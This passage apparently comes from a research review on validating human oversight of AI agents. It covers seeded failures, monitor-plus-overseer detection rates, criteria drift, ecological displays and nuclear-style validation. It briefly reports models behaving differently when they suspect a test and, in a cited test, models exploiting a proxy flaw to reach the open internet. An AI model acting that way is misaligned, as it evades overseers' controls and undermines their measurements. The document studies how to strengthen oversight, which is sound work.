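One explanation is that searchers decide both how much evidence they need to call something a target and how long to look before giving up. When targets are rare, they may require more evidence and give up sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look at fewer objects and decide faster that nothing is there.

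People can miss substantially more targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose four-fold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% among radiologists and 95% among baggage screeners, though rarity may not be the only cause.

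Checking an AI agent is a different task from finding a knife in a suitcase, because the overseer also has to reason about rules and goals. Still, *Looks Fine to Me* found a hint of a similar effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so this is weak evidence that even one success can make people less watchful.

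Research on vigilance is older and covers a slightly different problem. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* explains that people in vigilance experiments watch for brief signals, whereas a radiologist's image stays on the screen until she moves on. Overseers may do either kind of work, following a live trace where they have to notice events as they go by, or working through a queue of finished cases where they can take as long as they like with each one.

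Tests should match the kind of work the overseer does. If she watches a live trace, testers could plant faults throughout a full shift and compare the share she catches in the first and last hours. If she reviews a queue, they should also record how long she spends on cases without faults, because shorter times may mean that she is giving up the search sooner.

Matching the real fault rate is harder. If 0.5% of the refund agent's decisions are faulty and an overseer checks 160 random decisions per shift, she will need about 75 shifts to see 60 faults. A quicker test would give the same overseers two sets of cases, one with 50% faulty and one with 5%. If the share of faults they catch falls from 80% in the first set to 60% in the second, it will probably be lower still at 0.5%.

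Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in studies that told people after every image whether they had been right. When nearly everything is sound, nearly all of this feedback confirms that the overseer was right not to flag. A laboratory test with constant feedback may therefore overstate the effect in a workplace where overseers rarely learn whether they were right.

### Threat images at the airport

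Airports have long used threat image projection systems, which add a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. The screener decides whether the bag is safe, and the system records her decision and shows her that the threat was fictional. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at many airports must retrain and pass a test if they catch too few of these fictional threats.

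In a study of one airport, screeners caught 88% of the fictional threats. The airport would also have to track false alarms to find out how well screeners tell threats from harmless objects.

Some of the images also look unrealistic. Professional screeners, 51 in all, rated 600 of them and judged that 24% contained visual errors, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and 26% showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Overall, 34% had at least one of these problems. The rate was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for threats projected onto bags.

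The raters had time to study the images and an hour's introduction on what to look for, so a screener on duty might not notice all of these problems. But if she can tell that the fictional threats are fake, her hit rate will overstate how well she detects real ones. Worse, she might learn to look for visual errors instead of weapons.

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls, and 10% of the 250 ordinary trials contained a T. The researchers added 50 trials with feedback. For some students, these were scattered throughout and all contained a T. For the others, they came in one short block and half contained a T. Both groups found more Ts in the ordinary trials, and false alarms stayed at about 2% or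 less.

In a second experiment, people searched for both Ts and Os. When all the planted targets were Ts, people got better at finding Ts but not Os. The researchers then tracked the eye movements of 32 people who saw four times as many planted targets of one kind as of the other. Overall detection rose from 68% to 76%, and people looked first at objects that resembled the more common planted target.

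Regular seeded failures may keep overseers alert, but only to faults like the seeded ones. If a shop seeds only wrongly refused claims for broken goods, its overseers may get no better at noticing refunds paid to the wrong account, and the shop would not see this from their rising scores on the seeded cases.

Seeding the workload with known cases isn't necessarily the best way to improve detection. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that it did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. Using two readers costs more, though, and Becker and colleagues cite conflicting evidence on whether it reduces the effect of rarity.

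### Making a seeded failure believable

Suppose a tester takes a refund that the agent correctly paid and changes the decision to a refusal. If she changes nothing else, the trace will still contain the agent's reasons for paying, and the overseer may notice the mismatch without thinking about the policy. The tester also needs to change the agent's reasons, the order record and the message to the customer to match the refusal. Once the overseer has responded, the system must withdraw the false refusal before it reaches a real customer.

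Testers can check directly whether overseers recognize seeded failures as seeded. At the end of a shift, they could show overseers ten real and ten seeded failures and ask which are which. If the overseers do much better than guessing, the seeded failures are noticeably different from real ones. Testers should also compare hit rates on seeded failures with hit rates on real failures that were discovered later, although they may find few real failures to compare.

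### What the monitor and the overseer catch together

In many systems, the overseer sees only what an automated monitor flags. If the monitor flags 90% of faults and the overseer catches 80% of those, together they catch 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. Out of 100 faults, the monitor misses 10 and the overseer misses another 18. Even an overseer who caught every flagged fault would raise the total only to 90%.

The calculation leaves out cases that the overseer never opens. In the refund example, the monitor raises about 543 flags a day and the overseer has time to check 160. If she picks flags at random, she opens about 29% of them, and the end-to-end rate falls to 0.9 × 0.29 × 0.8, or about 21%. A company that reported only the 90% and 80% rates could seriously mislead readers.

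Testers also can't take the overseer's 80% from a separate experiment. She may catch more if the faults that the monitor flags are the obvious ones, or fewer if she sees so many false flags that she stops expecting real ones. The reliable way to find the combined rate is to send seeded failures through the whole process and count how many lead to correct interventions.

Pistillo and colleagues recommend that AI companies test their whole oversight process. Testers would plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden security hole, across all the agents' activity, including any activity the monitors don't cover. The company would then report the share of planted flaws that neither monitors nor people caught. Their report cites precedents in airport screening and in US clinical laboratories, which must process samples whose results are known but not disclosed to them alongside real patients'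 samples, or face sanctions.

The proposal also covers major decisions, such as whether to deploy a model. Agents would submit some deliberately flawed proposals, and the company would report how many the people responsible for the decision overrode. As a reason for concern, the report cites a trial in which AI agents were secretly assigned an option to favour, and people chose that option 86% of the time. Judging that figure also requires knowing how often people choose the same option without the agent's influence.

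Pistillo and colleagues concede that such tests probably make detection look better than it is, because both people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test. The tests may also make detection look worse than it is if testers who want a demanding test plant flaws much subtler than the agents usually produce. The planted flaws also include only those that somebody thought of. Replaying faults from past incidents would make the test more realistic, provided the reviewers don't remember them.

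The number of seeded flaws can also change the reviewers' work. Anthropic's reviewers read about 50 flagged transcripts a week. Adding 60 transcripts with seeded flaws in one week would more than double their workload, and they would soon realise that something was unusual. Adding five a week for 12 weeks would be less noticeable, but about one transcript in 11 would still contain a seeded flaw. If serious flaws are normally much rarer than that, the reviewers' hit rate will probably be higher in the test than in their normal work.

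These objections are good reasons not to treat the result as the true rate of missed flaws, but they don't justify skipping the test. If reviewers miss half of a set of fairly obvious seeded flaws, the company learns something important, even if some of the flaws looked artificial.

### No misses in 60 seeded failures

If overseers catch all 60 seeded failures in a test, testers can be only about 95% confident that the true miss rate for such faults is no higher than 5%. With a true miss rate of 5%, the chance of catching all 60 would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. If the refund agent makes 50 faulty decisions a day and overseers review all of them, a 5% miss rate would still leave two or three customers a day without help.

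If overseers miss none of the seeded failures, dividing three by the number of failures gives an approximate upper limit on their miss rate. With 300 failures, that limit is about 1%. If they miss three out of 60, the best estimate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 14%.

Comparing two interfaces requires even more seeded failures. Testers would need roughly 290 for each interface to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between hit rates of 70% and 80%.

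These calculations assume that the results are independent and that the failures tested are representative of the ones that matter. If one overseer judges 60 near-identical failures, the test mostly measures how well she handles that kind of failure. In *Looks Fine to Me*, a test with only billing defects would have given a hit rate of 75%, and one with only timetable defects would have given 8%. It's better to use many kinds of failure and several overseers, and to report results for each kind of failure.

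### Pausing the task to ask questions

An overseer may flag a case by luck or miss it because she was thinking about something else, so a hit or a miss doesn't show what she understood. Testers can learn more by measuring situation awareness, which is knowing what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. Gaube and colleagues think an overseer needs enough of this awareness to take over safely from an AI system.

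In the best-known method, Mica Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, participants work on a simulated task that testers pause at unpredictable moments. The screens go blank, and participants answer questions about the situation. The testers compare the answers with the simulation's records, then restart the task.

For the refund screen, testers could replay a recorded day and pause it at noon, a few hours after the policy changed. They might ask:

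- Which reason for a refund has the highest refusal rate at the moment?
- Has that rate changed since the start of the shift, and what might explain the change?
- If nobody intervenes, roughly how many more customers will the agent wrongly refuse today?

Each question covers a different part of situation awareness. An overseer who can't answer the first hasn't taken in what the display shows. If she answers it but thinks 30% is normal, she needs something to compare it with, such as last week's rate. If she understands the change but expects only a few more errors when the true figure is about 50, she may put off pausing the agent.

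Pausing the system to question overseers works best in a simulation, since nobody can safely freeze a live system. The pauses may also change how people work. After the first one, an overseer may start memorising refusal rates because she expects more questions. Testers can vary the questions and run some sessions without pauses to see whether she performs differently.

Blanking the screen also tests memory. An overseer who doesn't remember a rate but can find it in two seconds may be able to do her job, so it would be fairer to leave the display visible and time her answers. Overseers can also know what is happening and still not act, perhaps because they fear the consequences of pausing the agent. Testers therefore need to record what overseers do after the task restarts, as well as what they answer.

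## What do layered models assume about a stable domain, and does that hold for AI?

An organisation that spends five months designing and testing an oversight interface learns how well it suited the AI system, data and overseers during that time. Any of the three may have changed by the time the results arrive. Munzner's layers help designers work out which decision was wrong, but they don't obviously account for a decision that was right at first and became wrong later.

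### What has to hold still

Layered models assume that users already have problems, a vocabulary and a way of working before the designers arrive, and that these stay much the same until the designers have built and tested the lower layers. The data can change constantly, as server loads did in LiveRAC, but what the data mean, what users want to learn from them, and what counts as a problem must stay the same.

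Munzner never states this condition, so it is an inference from her paper. Several passages support it:

- She writes that a domain usually has its own vocabulary and "some existing workflow" for solving its problems. The designer's job is to learn a workflow that is already there.
- The threat she lists for this layer is that designers have described the problem wrongly and the users don't have it. She doesn't list the case of users who had the problem during the interviews but no longer have it when the tool arrives.
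- Her more rigorous test of the abstraction is a long field study of the finished tool in the users' real workflow. The result can support the designers' choices only if the workflow still resembles the one they studied.
- Her point that an early error affects every later layer applies equally to a change in the users' work.

One of her examples is a program that draws family trees for amateur genealogists. In ten years, they will probably still want to see who married whom, so its designers have little reason to worry about the assumption.

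Chatzimparmpas and Dimara (2026), in *DARE*, write that much AI and visualization infrastructure is "anchored in assumptions of stability". They mean AI systems trained towards fixed objectives, visual tools for well-bounded analysis, and decision tools designed for users who set their criteria in advance. The objection applies to any design process that starts with a description of the users' work and takes months to test that description. However, they don't direct it at Munzner's model, and they cite her textbook in support of keeping people involved in decisions.

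### A new model, or new software around it

Organisations can change an AI agent by replacing its model or its harness, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools and controls when a run stops. *An End-to-End Agent Auditing Engine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes A2E, a system that runs agents on standard tests and records what they do. With the same model, GPT-5.6-sol, the success rate on a test of conversational tool use ranged from 35% to 85% across nine harnesses.

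The effect of a new model also depended on the harness. On a web research test, two harnesses scored about the same with GPT-5.6-sol (58 and 57 out of 100), but with GLM-5.3 one fell to 6 and the other to 39. So an organisation that hears a model "scores a bit lower" still can't predict what its own agent will do.

An agent can also fail differently when its harness changes. Wang and colleagues compared two harnesses running the same model on the same task, making an old package work with a newer library. Both runs failed. In one, the agent made six calls to inspect the files and then stopped. In the other, it repaired the code, built and installed the package, and checked an example, but ran out of time before running the tests.

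An overseer used to the first agent could reasonably look for failures among short runs with no code changes, and a screen that lists those runs at the top would suit her well. If her employer switches to the second harness, the failures will be long, busy runs that lack a final check, and the same screen will put them at the bottom. The screen's drawing and code still work, but the abstraction layer now contains the wrong task.

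New AI abilities can invalidate the domain layer. The developers interviewed in 2025 rarely watched their agents, possibly because most tasks finished quickly. Someone responsible for an agent that works all day may have to decide partway through whether to let it continue, a job those interviews couldn't have covered. Updates also affect the algorithm layer. Wang and colleagues point out that some evaluation systems need continuous maintenance because harness interfaces and event formats change.

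These studies compared different agents. Nobody followed one group of overseers through an update, so the evidence that updates disrupt their work is indirect. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, so overseers who practise on test runs may learn about behaviour they won't see at work.

### Four clinical programs that nobody changed

The evidence on drifting inputs is more direct. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI programs in a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after deployment. The models, input definitions, alert thresholds and intended uses did not change.

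The study used two main measures. AUROC is the probability that a program gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome than to one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The calibration slope shows whether the predicted risks are the right size. It should be 1, and a lower slope means the predictions are too extreme.

| Program | AUROC before deployment | First 6 months | Later | Slope before deployment | First 6 months | Later |
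|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: deterioration in hospital | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| C: diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| D: outcome risk from scans | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

During the first six months, programs A and B still ranked patients almost as well as before, but their risk figures had already become unreliable. For program A's later period, Kopanitsa also reports a calibration intercept of −0.36, where 0 is ideal. If the slope and intercept describe one fitted line, a patient given an 80% risk by the program would have an actual risk of about 65%.

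An overseer could read "80%" correctly and still be misled, because the number's meaning has changed since the designers chose to show it. A safety officer whose dashboard plots only AUROC would see a fall from 0.82 to 0.81 and probably do nothing. Both problems are at the abstraction layer, since the displays contain the wrong data for the decision.

The decline was associated much more strongly with changes in how staff produced and recorded data than with changes in the patients. Missing inputs had the strongest association in programs A and B. The gaps grew most in recent vital signs, pending laboratory results, and unfinished notes. Shifts in patient demographics had no clear association in any program.

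This matters for the stable-domain assumption because designers study the workflow at the domain layer. Suppose a blank laboratory field used to mean that no doctor had ordered the test. If the laboratory gets slower, a blank may mean that a doctor was worried enough to order the test and is waiting for the result. The blank then means almost the opposite of what it did before, even though the field has the same name and the patients may be similar.

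The study covers only four anonymous programs in one organisation, and it can't show that missing data caused the decline, since something else may have caused both. Kopanitsa concludes that calibration deteriorates before ranking, which fits programs A and B well. Program D is less clear, because its AUROC also dropped noticeably in the first six months. The study excluded retrained or adjusted programs, so hospitals that maintain their programs may see less decline.

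### Charts that broke when the data changed

Changes in data can also break a display directly. In *Data Changes Everything*, Walny, Frisson and colleagues (2019) describe five projects in which they helped design public charts about energy, mostly with separate design and programming teams. They found that the data were rarely complete before work began.

In one project, designers arranged energy sources around a circle to show how Latin American countries generated power. Late in the process, the client added other countries for comparison, including China. Coal then took up so much of the circle that the original data shrank to a crowded slice at the side, and there was no money or time left for a new design. The data type and the task had not changed, so this was a failure at the encoding layer.

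A subtler change caused a problem at the abstraction layer. A chart of Canadian energy demand had separate categories for electricity and renewables, but the team switched to a new dataset that counted nearly all renewable energy as electricity. Nobody noticed, because renewables had already been a small category. The chart showed the data accurately, but readers could easily conclude that Canada used hardly any renewable energy.

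After the charts were published, the programmers handled quarterly updates and called in the designers if new values didn't fit the design. That arrangement would catch another case like China's, but probably not another change of category, because the numbers would look ordinary.

The refund screen could fail in the same way. Suppose the shop had merged its 400 daily requests about damaged goods into a "delivery problem" category with 1,600 other requests, which also had a 5% refusal rate. When the refusal rate for damaged goods then jumped from 5% to 30%, the 100 wrongful refusals would have raised the merged rate only from 5% to 10%.

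Walny and colleagues drew these cases from their own notes and discussions, so the cases show how a change can break a chart but not how often this happens. None of the charts was made for overseers. Still, a public chart of energy demand seems a much more stable setting than an AI agent at work, so designers of oversight interfaces should probably expect at least as much trouble.

### Standards that change as people grade

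An overseer's idea of what counts as a fault can change while she is looking for faults. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They asked nine people who build software on language models to judge a model's answers. For each of 100 tweets, the model had to identify and describe up to three well-known people, companies or other entities. Participants graded answers with a thumbs up or down, and a tool called EvalGen searched for automatic checks that matched their grades.

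Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad answers, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them first rejected any answer that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the answers varied, they wanted to require only that most entities were proper nouns. Others became unsure whether "Nike" was acceptable if the tweet contained only the hashtag "#Nike".

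One participant twice gave a bad grade to an answer that didn't seem bad, just to be consistent with earlier grades. The researchers describe a circular problem in which people need criteria to grade answers but need to grade answers to discover their criteria. The Magentic-UI users who changed their minds about what was correct may have had the same difficulty.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would settle with more time, because participants were adapting them to the model's behaviour, and new behaviour would prompt new criteria. They add that replacing the model could start the process again. This is plausible, but the study only shows that criteria change early on, because participants had at most 40 minutes and the study didn't follow them into deployment.

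*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also found that criteria changed as people reviewed outputs, but it asks how much of this is genuine drift and how much is a reaction to the particular outputs they saw. If it is a reaction, a different batch might reverse the change.

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers at Duke University rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart, to test whether their judgements were stable. Agreement between the two ratings was moderate (0.59, where 1 is perfect). The average rating rose by 0.44 points out of 10, but the 95% confidence interval (−0.12 to 1.01) includes zero, so there may have been no overall shift. The weight researchers gave to originality, clarity and other qualities didn't clearly change either.

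Despite its title, the study is better evidence of inconsistency than of drift, but inconsistency is still a problem for anyone comparing two versions of a system. The researchers also rated two sets of AI-generated ideas, and the second set scored 0.29 points higher. Since the unchanged idea had gained 0.44, the improvement may have come from the raters.

Standards can also change for the worse. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who evaluated AI answers over three rounds tended to reward length and the number of references, even when the references were doubtful. The participants who relaxed the proper-noun rule moved their standard closer to what the model was already producing. That may be sensible for a list of names, but it would be worrying in an overseer whose job is to notice when the agent falls short.

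At the domain layer, such a change alters what counts as a problem, and at the abstraction layer it alters which cases the screen should pick out. It also undermines measurements of whether overseers catch faults. Suppose testers prepare 50 faulty cases in January. By June, the overseers and their manager have agreed that 15 of them are acceptable. An overseer who flags the other 35 has caught every fault by the current standard, but her hit rate against the January answer key is 70%.

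### When the screen changes the job

An interface can change the work it was built for. Peer sharing, for example, gave the tutors new ideas about their role. Walny and colleagues noticed that data providers may also change what they release after seeing an early version of the chart.

In medicine, the effect can alter the data that evaluators use. Kopanitsa cites earlier work in which clinicians' responses to alerts influenced both a program's inputs and its outcomes. Program A, for instance, predicts transfers to intensive care, and ward staff review a list of the patients with the highest scores. If they treat those patients sooner and some avoid intensive care, the program will appear to have been wrong about them. Part of its apparent decline could therefore be due to successful treatment. However, the share of patients transferred stayed between 8.7% and 9.1%, which is some evidence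 against a large effect.

Suppose a manager sees the refund screen's new chart of refusal rates and tells overseers to keep every line below 10%. Overseers might then reverse refusals whenever a line gets close, whether or not the agent was right to refuse. Their reversals would keep the lines flat, so the chart would no longer show whether the agent has a problem.

The finished interface, which belongs to a lower layer, has changed the work that the designers began by studying, so the domain layer no longer describes that work accurately. There is less evidence for this change than for the others. None of these studies compared the same job with and without the interface over several months, so they can't show how large the effect usually is.

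### What the layers are for

Munzner answers some of this well. Her layers are categories for analysis, not a schedule, and she expects designers to iterate. She also says people can use the model afterwards to examine a project that followed a very different process. Walny and colleagues did something like this when they used her layers to describe their own design phase, although the data had repeatedly disrupted it.

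The categories remain useful even when a particular design has stopped working, because they separate failures that need different repairs. Coal crowding out everything else is one such failure, and a category changing its meaning is another. A team that knew only that "the data changed" might redraw the renewables chart several times without fixing it.

The abstraction layer may also outlast the domain it came from. "Find the group whose rate has changed" is a useful task for a refund overseer whichever model the shop uses. Wang and colleagues built A2E on a similar idea. It describes every agent's behaviour with a small vocabulary (agent, chain, model call, tool and skill), and a separate adapter for each harness translates its records into that vocabulary. Programmers can then support a new harness by writing an adapter, without changing the vocabulary.

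Their categories of measurement (reasoning, action, final answer and runtime quality) are likewise meant to stay fixed while developers add new measures under them. In the programming example, the records showed which agent stopped early and which ran out of time, although both scored zero on a pass-or-fail measure.

A2E's experiments show that one vocabulary can cover nine harnesses from about the same time. This is encouraging, but the experiments don't show that the vocabulary will still be adequate in two years, and they don't include human overseers. A fixed vocabulary may also hide new kinds of action. If an agent starts hiring people through a website, the record may show this as another tool call, which is correctly labelled but easy to overlook.

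Zhang and colleagues' results also offer some support for the defence. Researchers gave the same idea quite different scores on different days, but what they valued in an idea stayed fairly constant. Designers might therefore rely on overseers' priorities for longer than on their individual verdicts.

### Can designers iterate fast enough?

Iteration works well for correcting designers' mistakes about a stable domain, because each round can bring their understanding closer to the truth. If the domain is changing, a round is useful only if most of what the designers learn is still true when the next one starts.

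Suppose a team needs two months to build a new version of the refund screen and three months to run a field study as long as LiveRAC's. Suppose also that important changes to the agent or the overseers' work arrive at random, on average once every four months. The chance that none arrives during the five months is e^(−5/4), or about 29%. A two-week laboratory test of the chart would have an 88% chance of finishing before a change arrives. In a domain that changes on average once every two years, the five-month round would have an 81% chance.

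| | A major change every 4 months | A major change every 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week laboratory test | 88% | 98% |
| Five-month design and field study | 29% | 81% |

The outer layers take the longest to test and are also the most likely to be affected when AI systems change. A new model probably won't change how well people read a line chart, so an encoding experiment is quick and its results should stay valid. Testing whether refusal rates are the right thing to show takes months, and the answer may depend on the model.

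The available figures suggest that this can happen in practice. Across Kopanitsa's four programs, the average calibration slope had fallen by 0.08 within three months of deployment, so risk figures could have become noticeably less reliable during a field study as long as LiveRAC's. Shankar and colleagues' participants changed their criteria within a single session, so criteria can shift even during a short laboratory test.

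Iteration therefore only partly answers the objection. When a model update interrupts a field study, some findings still apply. Overseers may well still need to compare rates by reason, for example, even if most errors no longer involve damaged goods. Designers who recorded both findings as facts about the domain will find it hard to know which to keep.

### Treating an unstable problem as normal

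In *Criteria for Rigor in Visualization Design Study*, Meyer and Dykes (2019) treat a shifting problem definition as a sign of good collaboration and a measure of success. They say that design studies deal with "wicked" problems, which have no definitive boundaries and no natural stopping point, and that designers learn what the problem is partly by proposing solutions.

They accept that Munzner's model helps researchers test some of their claims, but say it offers no guidance on how to arrive at new knowledge through reflection. They don't expect another team to reproduce a design study, since the result depends on the people involved. Instead, they propose six criteria for rigour. A study should be:

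- informed by existing designs and research;
- reflexive, meaning that researchers examine their own influence on the work;
- abundant in observations, voices and alternative designs;
- plausible, with evidence for its claims;
- resonant, so that others can learn from it and use it;
- transparent enough for readers to scrutinise.

The reflexive and transparent criteria are particularly helpful when a domain keeps changing. If designers record when they observed something and why they changed their minds, a later team can judge whether the reasons still apply. LiveRAC's researchers, for example, reported that they learned late that engineers cared less about old alarms than they had expected.

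But in that case the researchers' understanding changed, while the engineers' priorities may have been the same all along. A new AI model changes the job itself. Meyer and Dykes mostly discuss problems that designers and users reshape together, and their advice is harder to follow when a supplier changes the problem without consulting either group. Abundance also takes time in the field. Meyer and Dykes link abundance to saturation, the point at which more observation brings no new insights, and a team whose AI system changes every few months may never reach that point.

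Meyer and Dykes's approach also can't replace a test of whether overseers catch faults. Researchers can reasonably disagree about how to interpret an overseer's boredom, but whether a wrongly refused customer has received the money is a matter of fact. Meyer and Dykes say that visualization research benefits from controlled experiments as well as interpretation.

Chatzimparmpas and Dimara's DARE is a framework for designing systems that support ill-defined decisions, in which goals, options or criteria may shift while people are deciding. DARE stands for deliberation (people and the system work out criteria together), agency (people keep control of the criteria), resilience (the system copes with messy data and changing goals) and empathy (the system's designers consider everyone affected).

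One of their illustrations is an analyst who looks for money laundering. She starts with rough rules, such as flagging repeated small transfers within three days and any transaction above €10,000. Algorithms test these against the records and show her which accounts the rules catch, where the rules conflict and what data are missing. She then revises the rules and repeats the process. What counts as suspicious will keep changing, because criminals adapt and auditors reinterpret old cases.

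This is much closer to an overseer's situation than a design process that requires her to explain her criteria once, at the start. Even so, DARE divides every decision into the same four phases, with criteria central to all of them, much as Munzner gives every design the same four layers. Both approaches therefore rely on stable categories, and they differ mainly over how much designers can safely put into those categories in advance.

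DARE leaves open a harder problem for oversight, how to tell a better standard from a weaker one. Suppose the refund overseers stop objecting when the agent refuses a customer whose photograph is blurred. They may have learned that most blurred photographs accompany false claims, or they may have grown used to the agent's refusals. A record of their changing criteria could look the same in both cases, so the shop would have to find out what had been in the customers' parcels.

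## How can an interface be validated while the AI system keeps changing?

If a field study takes three months and the AI system changes every four, testing slightly faster won't help much. Designers can build the interface around things that change slowly, so that fewer test results become outdated. They can also make tests easier to repeat and decide in advance which changes require which tests. Nuclear engineers have worked on versions of this problem for decades, and some newer proposals come from medicine.

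### Displaying what must always hold

*Ecological Interface Design* (Vicente and Rasmussen, 1992) objects to the common practice of listing the events operators might face and providing the information for each. It argues that this can't work for events nobody thought to list, which it considers the main cause of life-threatening accidents in large industrial systems. The paper instead proposes that the display show the system's constraints, which are relationships that hold whenever the system works properly. For example, water that flows into a tank must either stay there or flow out. If the measurements don't add up, there is a leak or a bad sensor, and an operator can tell that something is wrong without having seen that fault before.

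To find the constraints, designers describe the same system at several levels, which together form an abstraction hierarchy. Moving up a level explains why something is there, and moving down explains how it works. The original five levels are for industrial plants, but designers could fill them in for the refund agent roughly like this:

| Level | What it describes | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
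| Functional purpose | What the system is for | Customers get the refunds they are owed, and the shop doesn't pay false claims |
| Abstract function | Flows of mass, energy, information or value | Every request is paid, refused or waiting; payments match approvals |
| Generalized function | The basic jobs it does | Reading claims, checking orders, applying the policy, paying |
| Physical function | Components and their connections | The model, its harness, the order database, the payment service |
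| Physical form | Appearance and location | Where each program runs, and which version it is |

The display has to include every quantity in a constraint. Suppose the agent approves 8,800 refunds in a day and a software fault pays 30 of them twice. Neither the 8,800 approvals nor the 8,830 payments would look odd alone, but the overseer would notice the mismatch if she saw them side by side. This comparison would remain useful even if the shop replaced the model.

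Shortcuts are less durable. During the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators used the level in one vessel to judge how much coolant the reactor had. This shortcut usually worked, but when the coolant began to boil, they mistook a vessel containing mainly steam for one containing plenty of water. The refund agent's overall refusal rate is a similar shortcut, informative only while the requests and the policy stay much the same.

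### A test with six nuclear crews

*Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design* (Lau, Jamieson and colleagues, 2008) tested ecological displays in a full simulator of a boiling-water reactor. Six licensed crews from an identical plant used a computer version of the plant's old wall panels, an improved version with small trend charts, and the ecological displays. The ecological displays covered only the turbine side, so the researchers scored only the turbine operators.

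Each crew used each display in two scenarios, one that plant procedures could resolve and one they couldn't. The first five to ten minutes, before any alarm, tested whether operators noticed the problem, and the next 30 to 40 minutes tested how they handled it. Experts had listed the best actions beforehand, and another expert watched the crews and awarded up to three points for each action.

The ecological displays clearly helped only with noticing problems that no procedure covered. If the display's effect did not depend on the combination of scenario type and phase, a pattern at least this strong would appear about 2% of the time (F(2,9) = 6.08, p = 0.02). This dependence accounted for 12% of the variation in scores, after adjustment for operators' reported workload.

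This is encouraging, since the displays are meant to help with unexpected problems. However, the theory also predicted that operators would handle those problems better once they had noticed them, and they didn't. The expert who awarded the points presumably knew which display each crew had. Studies in this field also tend to have few participants. Anokhin and Ivkin's *Evaluation of Ecological Interface Design for Supporting Cognitive Activity* reports a four-month trial at the Leningrad plant's simulator, again with only six licensed operators.

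### Does an AI agent have anything like physics?

The accounting rules for the shop's money are almost as firm as a conservation law, but nobody knows of a comparable rule for the model's judgement. In the refund example, the agent normally pays 8,800 requests a day and refuses 1,200. After someone rewords the policy, it pays 8,700 and refuses 1,300. Both days add up to 10,000 and every payment matches an approval, so a display of accounting constraints would not reveal the wrongful refusals.

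The refusals break a rule at the top of the hierarchy, that customers get what they are owed, but the shop has no instrument to measure whether they do. Vicente and Rasmussen concede that existing sensors can't measure some of the higher-level quantities, and that the method works only as far as designers understand the system. This limit is much more serious for a language model than for a turbine.

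The agent usually refuses 5% of claims for damaged goods, but that rate could rise for a good reason, such as a wave of false claims, or stay at 5% while the agent refuses the wrong 20 people. The screen should therefore flag a changed rate as a reason to look at cases and a mismatch in payments as a definite fault.

Permissions fall somewhere in between. An instruction in the prompt to refund no more than €200 is not a firm constraint, because the model may ignore it. A limit in the payment software is firmer, but it can still fail, unlike a physical constraint such as the conservation of energy in a turbine. *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, cites an internal OpenAI test in which models exploited an unknown flaw in a proxy server and reached the open internet.

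So an ecological display could give the shop lasting protection against double payments and missing records, but much less against bad decisions that leave the accounts in order. Nobody has yet shown in a controlled test that such a display helps people oversee AI agents.

### Rehearsals with trained crews

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expects the companies it regulates to test equipment, software, procedures and people together, which it calls integrated system validation. NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model*, published in 2012, tells its staff how to judge such a test. Several of its requirements would suit AI oversight:

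- The people who run the test had no part in the design.
- The participants are real operators who haven't taken part in earlier evaluations. They train until their performance is stable, but never on the test scenarios themselves.
- The scenarios include normal work, failed displays, sudden jumps in workload and problems that no procedure fully covers. Testers avoid relying on textbook accidents or on events that they expect to end well.
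- Testers decide in advance which measures determine a pass and which only help to explain the result.

For the refund agent, testers could run a copy of the system on recorded requests. In one scenario, someone rewords the policy midway through a quiet shift. In another, the automated monitor stops working without an alert. The shop might pass the interface only if overseers hold the right group of refusals within an hour and leave the sound cases alone.

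Burugupalli and colleagues also want testers to check whether the reviewer can still see and challenge a failure at the point where she is supposed to step in. A reviewer who sees only a final recommendation may reject an implausible one, but she can't tell that the agent skipped a source two steps earlier. If the approval step comes too early, she has little control over what the agent does afterwards. She also needs enough authority and time to prevent or contain the harm.

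The NRC looks for a new validation after changes that may alter people's tasks, make those tasks more demanding, or affect displays and procedures in ways that could worsen performance. It doesn't intend plants to repeat the whole validation on a schedule, and a minor change may not need one. Between validations, the plant tracks how well its staff perform, for instance during simulator training. An organisation that oversees AI agents could use seeded failures to track how well its overseers perform.

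The guide is based on long engineering practice, but it reports no experiment on how many bad designs these rehearsals catch. Even if 12 overseers all pass a scenario, the true failure rate among similar overseers could be as high as about 22%.

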